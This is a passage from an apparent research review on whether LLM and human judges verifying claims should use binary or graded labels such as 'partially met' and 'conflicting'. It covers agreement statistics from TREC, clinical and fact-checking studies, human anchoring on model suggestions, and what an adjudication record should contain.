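The material being judged probably matters more than the number of labels. A TREC judge compared a sentence with a passage that was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of the passage. The clinical quotations averaged fewer than 210 characters for every model. The clinical judge was also a newer model, and its verdict was the majority of three attempts.

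The clinical study's sample may also have made agreement look better. Zhang and colleagues chose 30 claims that the model had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither, so the rare label was much more common than in the full data. Both annotators also knew the project well. On the full data, kappa between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two other model judges was lower, at 0.79 for GPT-5 mini and 0.65 for Grok 4.3.

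For a company search, this suggests that shortening the evidence may raise agreement more than removing a label would. A verifier that quotes the line with the headcount gives a reviewer much less to misread than one that links to a whole filing.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

A verifier can be reliable in four different ways, and the evidence doesn't favour the same scheme for each.

A verdict is repeatable if another judgment of the same case gives the same verdict. In *SLR-EVAL*, a third label lowered average agreement by 1.8 points, which suggests that two labels have a slight advantage. The effect of a partial label is less certain. In the clinical study, Grok 4.3 accepted fewer claims as fully supported than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did for each of the 14 models being judged. For example, Grok accepted 53.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims, while DeepSeek accepted 73.5%. The two judges disagreed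 about what counts as full support, so a yes-or-no question about full support would have the same problem.

High repeatability can also be misleading, because a verifier that returns "met" for every company is perfectly repeatable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, the student panel and the model panel were each highly reliable on every scale when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but agreement between the two panels was lower.

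The strongest argument for using two labels is that they agree better with human judgments. This advantage remains after rescaling in the studies of research reports, and kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.47 in the TREC data when "partial" counts as "no". But the advantage nearly disappears in the clinical data and can reverse when "partial" counts as "yes". The evidence therefore supports asking "is the criterion fully met?" more than it supports binary verdicts in general.

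The number of labels seems to have little effect on how systems rank. Sharma and colleagues found the same order of three research systems under both schemes. In *SLR-EVAL*, removing the penalty for contradictions raised the scores of the 23 agents by 0.026 to 0.082 but left their order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.985. As in Farzi's study, a ranking can hold even when individual labels are unreliable. GPT-4o matched the human judges on only 56% of TREC labels, yet the model's and the judges' rankings of the competing systems had a Kendall rank correlation above 0.79.

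How partial cases are counted can matter much more. If partial support counts as "yes" in the clinical study, 11 of the 14 models score between 98.2% and 100%, which leaves almost no difference to rank them by. If it counts as "no", the same 11 models range from 33.8% to 79.0%. Claude Opus 5 drops from 99.7% to 37.8%, although only two of its 645 quoted claims had no support at all. Yes-or-no verdicts can rank these models usefully here, but only if partial support counts as "no".

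When sources conflict, the most important part of reliability is avoiding unwarranted verdicts. The evidence on this favours graded labels, at least where conflicts are common or missing them has serious consequences. When Xu's panel had a "conflicting" label and instructions for using it, it gave yes-or-no verdicts on conflicting claims far less often, but it got more of the clear claims wrong.

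If a scheme has no label for conflicting sources, agreement scores can't detect when raters give a definite verdict despite a conflict. Two raters agree perfectly if they both return "met" for a company whose sources give contradictory headcounts of 480 and 620.

### The experiment nobody has run

Sharma, Huang and their colleagues merged graded verdicts after the judges had given them, so their comparisons don't show how the same judges would have answered a yes-or-no question. A judge who would label a criterion "partially satisfied" might well answer "yes" to such a question, as the experts who assessed research plans for Goel and colleagues tended to do.

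Some evidence suggests that changing the scale changes the judgment itself. When models in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* scored the same summaries and chatbot answers on different scales, their scores were noticeably inconsistent, even after the researchers converted them to a common range. The models were much more consistent on tasks with clearer criteria, such as sentence similarity.

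The closest precedent with human judges is *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020). Crowd workers searched the web for evidence and judged 180 statements by politicians on a scale with three, six or 101 levels. Each worker used only one scale, and ten workers judged every statement on each scale.

Agreement with expert fact-checkers was similar on all three scales, so the extra levels neither helped nor hurt much. But average scores for the same statements correlated across scales at only about 0.55 to 0.6 for American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian ones. Some of that difference is probably noise, since workers agreed very little with each other even when they used the same scale. The study had no yes-or-no scale and did not select statements for conflicting evidence.

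A better experiment would use cases from a verifier's own searches, including some in which credible sources disagree about one criterion and some in which the sources agree. Without the second kind, a verifier could do well by returning "conflicting" every time. Researchers would randomly assign each person to either the binary or the graded scheme, while models would judge each case under both schemes in separate conversations. Merging the graded verdicts into yes or no would then show how much a merged "no" differs from a "no" that the judge chose.

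The reference answer should not depend on either scheme. For headcounts, the researchers could ask each company how many people it employed on the date in question, and record which cases they still couldn't settle. They would decide in advance what happens after each verdict. For example, the rule could be to add the company to the list after "met", drop it after "not met", search again after "insufficient", and send the case to a reviewer after "partially met" or "conflicting". Each scheme's score would be the total penalty for wrong decisions, extra searches and reviews.

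Such a score could reverse the usual result. Suppose a binary verifier matches the reference on 88 of 100 companies, and its 12 wrong decisions cost 10 each, for a total of 120. A graded verifier matches on only 80. In 15 of its 20 mistakes, it confuses "partially met" with "conflicting", but both labels send the company to a reviewer. The other five are wrong decisions, which cost 50 in total. If 25 companies go to review at a cost of 2 each and the reviewers decide correctly, the graded verifier's total is 100, so it is cheaper despite its lower agreement. If each review costs 3, its total rises to 125 and the binary verifier is cheaper.

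## What human adjudication can settle

The cost comparison between the binary and the graded verifier assumed that reviewers always decide correctly. Real reviewers miss passages, interpret vague criteria differently, and may accept a label because a model suggested it. Their decisions can still settle many disputes, depending on the cause of the dispute and what the reviewers saw before deciding.

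### Four ways people take part

People can label cases from scratch, edit labels that a model has proposed, decide only the cases where earlier raters disagreed, or set the reference labels that researchers use to score a verifier. Many projects combine several of these.

| What people do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Label from scratch | How often a person and a model reach the same label independently | Which of them is right when they differ |
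| Edit a model's label | Whether people find the label acceptable | What they would have chosen without it |
| Decide disputed cases | Which label a further reader prefers | Whether the undisputed labels are right |
| Set the reference labels | How closely a verifier matches these people | Whether these people share a mistake |

People can start editing before there are any verdicts. For the 2025 TREC track, Upadhyay and colleagues had two OpenAI models divide each search request into subtopics, and people then reviewed the lists and corrected them where necessary. If a reviewer failed to notice that a list lacked an important subtopic, checking the grades that assessors later based on that list would not reveal the gap.

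Adjudicating only disputed cases saves a lot of work, but it misses shared mistakes. If a model and an annotator both miss that a filing is two years old, their verdicts agree and nobody checks the company again.

Mistakes in reference labels can also lower a good verifier's score. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates tests that decide whether a model can replace human annotators. When only the humans were biased towards certain labels, a better model's pass rate fell to about 90%, because the model agreed with them less often. When the humans and the model had the same bias, the better model passed every time, so the test did not reveal their shared bias.

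### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The TREC 2024 study by Thakur and colleagues used the first three of these methods. It covered answers from 45 systems on 36 topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and collected 10,907 human judgments. Its agreement figures for GPT-4o, now an old model, are weak evidence about current models, but the study is still informative about the human judges.

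For 22 topics, judges trained by NIST labelled each pair of an answer sentence and a cited passage from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. An independent person later relabelled 537 of the disagreements from scratch, up to 15 per topic.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Person and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56% | 72% |
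| GPT-4o chose full support, person chose no support | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| All other disagreements | 38% | 22% |
| Rechecked disagreements: independent judge matched the first person | 31% | 37% |
| Rechecked disagreements: independent judge matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |

The rise from 56% to 72% could reflect correction, since a person who missed a supporting sentence may look again after seeing "full support". It could also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The 14 topics may also have been easier, since no topic appeared in both conditions.

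The most extreme disagreements, in which GPT-4o chose full support and the person chose none, were about as common in both conditions, while the others nearly halved. Thakur and colleagues infer that people tended to accept the model's label unless it was obviously wrong. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would correction if a second look mostly changes people's minds about borderline cases.

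The recheck gives some reason to doubt the people's edits. The independent judge matched the first person about a third of the time, which is roughly the rate expected from choosing among the three labels at random. This held even when the first person had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, presumably for a reason. However, if people accepted wrong labels from GPT-4o, those cases are among the agreements, which nobody relabelled, so the study can't show how much of the rise came from anchoring.

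Thakur and colleagues take the recheck as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. But the independent judge may also have been more lenient. The judge chose full support for half of the rechecked pairs, while the first judges chose no support for 47% and GPT-4o chose partial support for about half. When people labelled from scratch, GPT-4o gave the higher of the two labels in about 70% of disagreements. A lenient independent judge would therefore side with GPT-4o more often, even if GPT-4o and the first judges had read equally carefully.

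Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, also agreed with GPT-4o more than with the people. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the pairs from the first condition and 0.46 for those from the second, while its kappa with the people was below zero for both. The models' agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because both chose partial support for about half of the pairs and may have made the same mistakes.

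### Mistakes on both sides

Some disagreements had a clear answer. The claim that Taylor Swift and the singer Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated appeared explicitly in the passage, but the human judge chose "no support". The human judge also chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles, although the passage didn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic.

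GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same thing, and it sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and chose "full support" for a claim that the passage only partly backed.

People can settle cases like these by pointing to the words in the passage. But using such decisions to correct only the disputed labels would distort the scores, because every original agreement would count as correct without being checked. Suppose the organisers had replaced every disputed from-scratch label with the independent judge's, and the rechecked sample was typical. GPT-4o would then agree with 56% + 0.51 × 44% = 78% of the final labels, and the first judges with 56% + 0.31 × 44% = 70%.

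GPT-4o's scores and the human scores had a rank correlation above 0.79, which means they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Scores for a single system on a single topic varied much more.

Results from another TREC track suggest that agreement on rankings depends on the task. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes an automatic judge for systems that help people assess whether news is trustworthy. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.872 for the systems' reports but 0.678 for the questions they suggested readers ask. About 6% of system pairs would change order between the human and automatic rankings for reports, and 16% for questions.

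### How strongly a model's label can pull people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring more directly by comparing labels given to the same texts with and without a model's suggestions. Crowdworkers read 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each quotation in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one.

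Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. One version of the interface identified the suggestions as AI-generated.

These changes made GPT-4 look much better, although its own labels stayed the same. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The findings also changed, since the first group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations and the second applied it to 19.

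Agreement among people also rose. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels. A project that used agreement among its annotators as a sign of quality would have counted this as an improvement. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

The effect may well be smaller at TREC, because identifying themes in a conversation takes more interpretation than judging whether a passage supports a sentence, and crowdworkers may defer to a model more than trained judges do. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less susceptible.

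A simple precaution is to reveal the model's label only after the person has chosen one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators worked in this order, and an expert later decided a set of disputed cases. The model still helped by finding examples that people had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

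*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, used the same order. People first labelled alone, then reviewed the cases where they disagreed with the model, this time seeing its label and reasons. On review, they often found the model's label acceptable. The paper reports this as a measure of acceptability and warns against reading it as independent agreement.

Researchers could also test for anchoring by deliberately showing reviewers a few wrong labels. If reviewers accept many of these, their approval of the other labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

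### Reviewing labels from a panel of models

A majority of the three human reviewers agreed with 92% of the sampled document labels from Mishra and colleagues' panel of models, but the reviewers had seen the labels first. Each person reviewed the same 100 pairs of a query and a document, split about evenly among "supports", "partially supports" and "irrelevant", and could keep the panel's label or replace it. All three reviewers agreed with one another on 83 pairs.

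Reviewers replaced the panel's label in 27 of their 300 ratings, always with a neighbouring one, so none changed "supports" to "irrelevant" or the reverse. Sixteen of the changes were between "supports" and "partially supports", which count equally in the researchers' factual grounding score. Only the other 11 could affect whether a document counted as evidence.

The review is good evidence that the panel rarely made gross mistakes. But all three reviewers had seen the same label, so their Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 may be higher than three people working alone would have reached.

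In a second review, two people checked the kind of conflict that the panel had assigned to each of the 943 training and validation examples. At least one of them disagreed with the panel on 171 examples. The panel had labelled 158 examples as conflicting opinions, compared with 120 in the first reviewers' labels. The researchers used the review to estimate reliability and left the released labels unchanged, so someone who reads only that people reviewed the dataset might wrongly assume that it includes the reviewers' corrections.

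### Two reviewers and twenty claims

The 20-claim trial in Xu's study comes closest to a direct human check of the "conflicting" label. Two reviewers independently decided for each claim whether to preserve the conflict or resolve it.

With five options and a written guide, the reviewers gave the same answer on 10 of the 20 claims, for a kappa of 0.349. When Xu merged the options into two (preserve the conflict or don't), raw agreement rose to 15 claims but kappa fell to −0.136.

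Kappa is negative because the reviewers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. One chose to preserve the conflict for three claims and the other for two, with no claim in common, so all 15 agreements were on claims that both thought should not be labelled as conflicts. At these rates, chance alone would give agreement on 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 78% of claims, and the reviewers agreed on 75%. After discussing the five disputed claims, they kept one as a conflict.

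Twenty claims are far too few to estimate how often AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels are wrong. But the trial shows that two people using the same guide can fail to agree on even one example of the label, which is a serious problem for a study that counts how often models miss it.

The claims themselves caused some of the trouble. One person read the 20 claims without their evidence and judged that 9 had no definite condition under which they would be true. Four lacked a date or period. Four used a word such as "secure", "unfair" or "life-saving" without defining it. The last was about an open-ended set of future experiments.

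Suppose someone claims that crime is rising, and the evidence shows a fall over the past year but a rise over the past decade. A reviewer who assumes the claim is about the past year will answer "refuted", while one who considers both periods may answer "conflicting". Both have read the evidence correctly. A third reviewer could break the tie, but only by choosing a period, because the claim doesn't specify one.

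The same can happen with a vague word. If a claim calls a voting system secure, and one audit found two minor faults, the reviewers may agree on every fact and still disagree on the verdict. More evidence about the faults wouldn't help until someone decides what "secure" requires. Xu concludes that in a larger review, reviewers should first establish whether each claim can be answered, and only then check whether the sources conflict.

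AVeriTeC's overall kappa of 0.619 doesn't show how reliably annotators applied the conflicting label because, as Xu points out, a rare label can be much less reliable than the average suggests. If the 100 relabelled claims had the test set's mix, only about six were conflicting. If the annotators had disagreed on all six, raw agreement would have been just six percentage points lower than if they had agreed on them all. With so few cases, even a separate figure for the conflicting label would have been weak evidence of its reliability.

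### When two experts and two models disagree

Deka and Singh (2026) had better conditions for a human check in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*. Their systems judge health claims and write the evidence for each verdict. Two master's students in biotechnology read a one-page guide, labelled five practice items and discussed their differences. They then separately assessed 100 outputs, with trusted reference evidence provided and the system's name hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 assessed the same outputs under the same guide.

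| Question | The two people agreed | Kappa between the two people | At least three of the four raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system's verdict correct? | 69% | 0.265 | 63% |
| Is its written evidence supported? | 56% | 0.391 | 45% |
| Is that evidence useful? | 48% | 0.155 | 68% |
| Is there a safety concern? | 62% | 0.250 | 73% |

The 45% figure includes ratings from two models as well as two people, so it doesn't measure how often experts agree. Raters also had five options for that question and three for each of the others. Deka and Singh deliberately included many difficult outputs, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. Still, the two people agreed on barely more than half of the evidence ratings, despite the practice round and the shared guide.

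Deka and Singh didn't let a model decide the disputed cases. Doing so would have been risky, because the final labels would have depended heavily on which model broke the ties. On the 69 outputs where the two people agreed about the verdict, one model matched them 86% of the time and the other only 20%. On usefulness, both models matched the people's shared answer 85% of the time, so a model that works as a tie-breaker for one question may fail at another.

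Leaving cases unresolved also has a drawback, because it makes the system's overall accuracy uncertain. The main results include only the 69 outputs on which the two people agreed, and the system's verdict was correct in 13 of them, or 19%. For all 100 outputs, the share could be anywhere from 13%, if every disputed verdict was wrong, to 44%, if every one was right.

### Keeping disagreement as data

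Xu cites two works for the view that a final label can remove useful information. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that people kept disagreeing about whether one text follows from another, even as the researchers collected more ratings and varied the context. It proposed comparing models with the whole distribution of plausible human answers. Plank (2022) extended the argument to building datasets and to training and evaluating models.

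Suppose ten reviewers assess the company with three headcounts, and six answer "met", three "conflicting" and one "not met". If the majority sets the reference label, a verifier gets no credit for returning either "conflicting" or "not met". If the score is instead the share of reviewers who gave the same answer, "met" earns 0.6, "conflicting" 0.3 and "not met" 0.1. A verifier that returns probabilities could match all three shares.

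Researchers can summarise such a split by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of reviewers who chose each label. The entropy is 0 if all reviewers agree and 1.58 if they divide equally among three labels. Here it is 1.30, so a user would know that this "met" is much less secure than a unanimous one.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that entropy was the strongest predictor of how closely models agreed with human annotators across four tasks. Models had the most trouble with texts that people also disagreed about. When a model and a person disagree, other people may well disagree about the case too, so a single adjudicator may only add another opinion.

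A distribution of verdicts can reflect mistakes and small-sample noise as well as real disagreement. The TREC judge who overlooked the sentence about Joe Jonas made a mistake, and recording that judgment as a minority view would preserve the error. If 60% of all qualified reviewers would answer "met", the share in a group of ten would typically differ from that by about 15 percentage points.

Disagreement among reviewers is different from disagreement among sources. Ten reviewers may all agree that two filings contradict each other, or they may split over a single clear filing because the criterion is vague. A program that labeled every split vote "conflicting" would wrongly report a conflict between sources in the second case. A six-to-four vote also doesn't mean that a company has a 60% chance of meeting the criterion, since all ten reviewers may have read the same outdated page.

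Many uses need a single decision, which a rule can produce without discarding the individual judgments. A grant office might require nine out of ten reviewers to answer "met", while a sales team using the same judgments might accept six.

A person can also look for the missing fact, which a vote can't supply. Emailing the company might establish which headcount applies, but adding more readers of the same filing and news report won't.

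### What an adjudication record should contain

A final label alone doesn't show whether a reviewer corrected a misreading, chose a meaning for a vague word, found new evidence or accepted a model's suggestion. The problems in these studies suggest what else reviewers could record. In the example below, two reviewers assess the company with the two figures for June.

| Entry | Example | Problem it addresses |
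|---|---|---|
| Exact criterion, with date and definitions | At least 500 permanent employees worldwide on 30 June | Claims without a period or a clear standard |
| Evidence each reviewer saw | The filing and the news report, with no outside search | Reviewers who judged different material |
| First labels, and what each reviewer had already seen | A: conflicting; B: not met; neither had seen another label | Anchoring |
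| Passage behind each label | "480 permanent staff" in the filing; "620 people" in the report | Overlooked passages and answers from memory |
| Reason for the disagreement | B assumed that the report included contractors | Different readings that look like careless ones |
| Decision and its basis | Not met; the company confirmed that 140 of the 620 were contractors | Guesses that look like findings |
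| Change to the released label | From "conflicting" to "not met" | Reviews that leave the data unchanged |

Reviewers should complete the first entry before they discuss the evidence, because a later change to the criterion can make an earlier label look wrong. If they change the criterion, they should label the case again under the new wording and keep the old labels.

Adjudicators must be allowed to mark a case "unresolved." If the company hadn't replied, B's assumption about contractors would have been plausible, but the two sources would not have confirmed it. The adjudicators should then record both figures, note that nobody knows whom the report counted, and state what evidence would settle the case.
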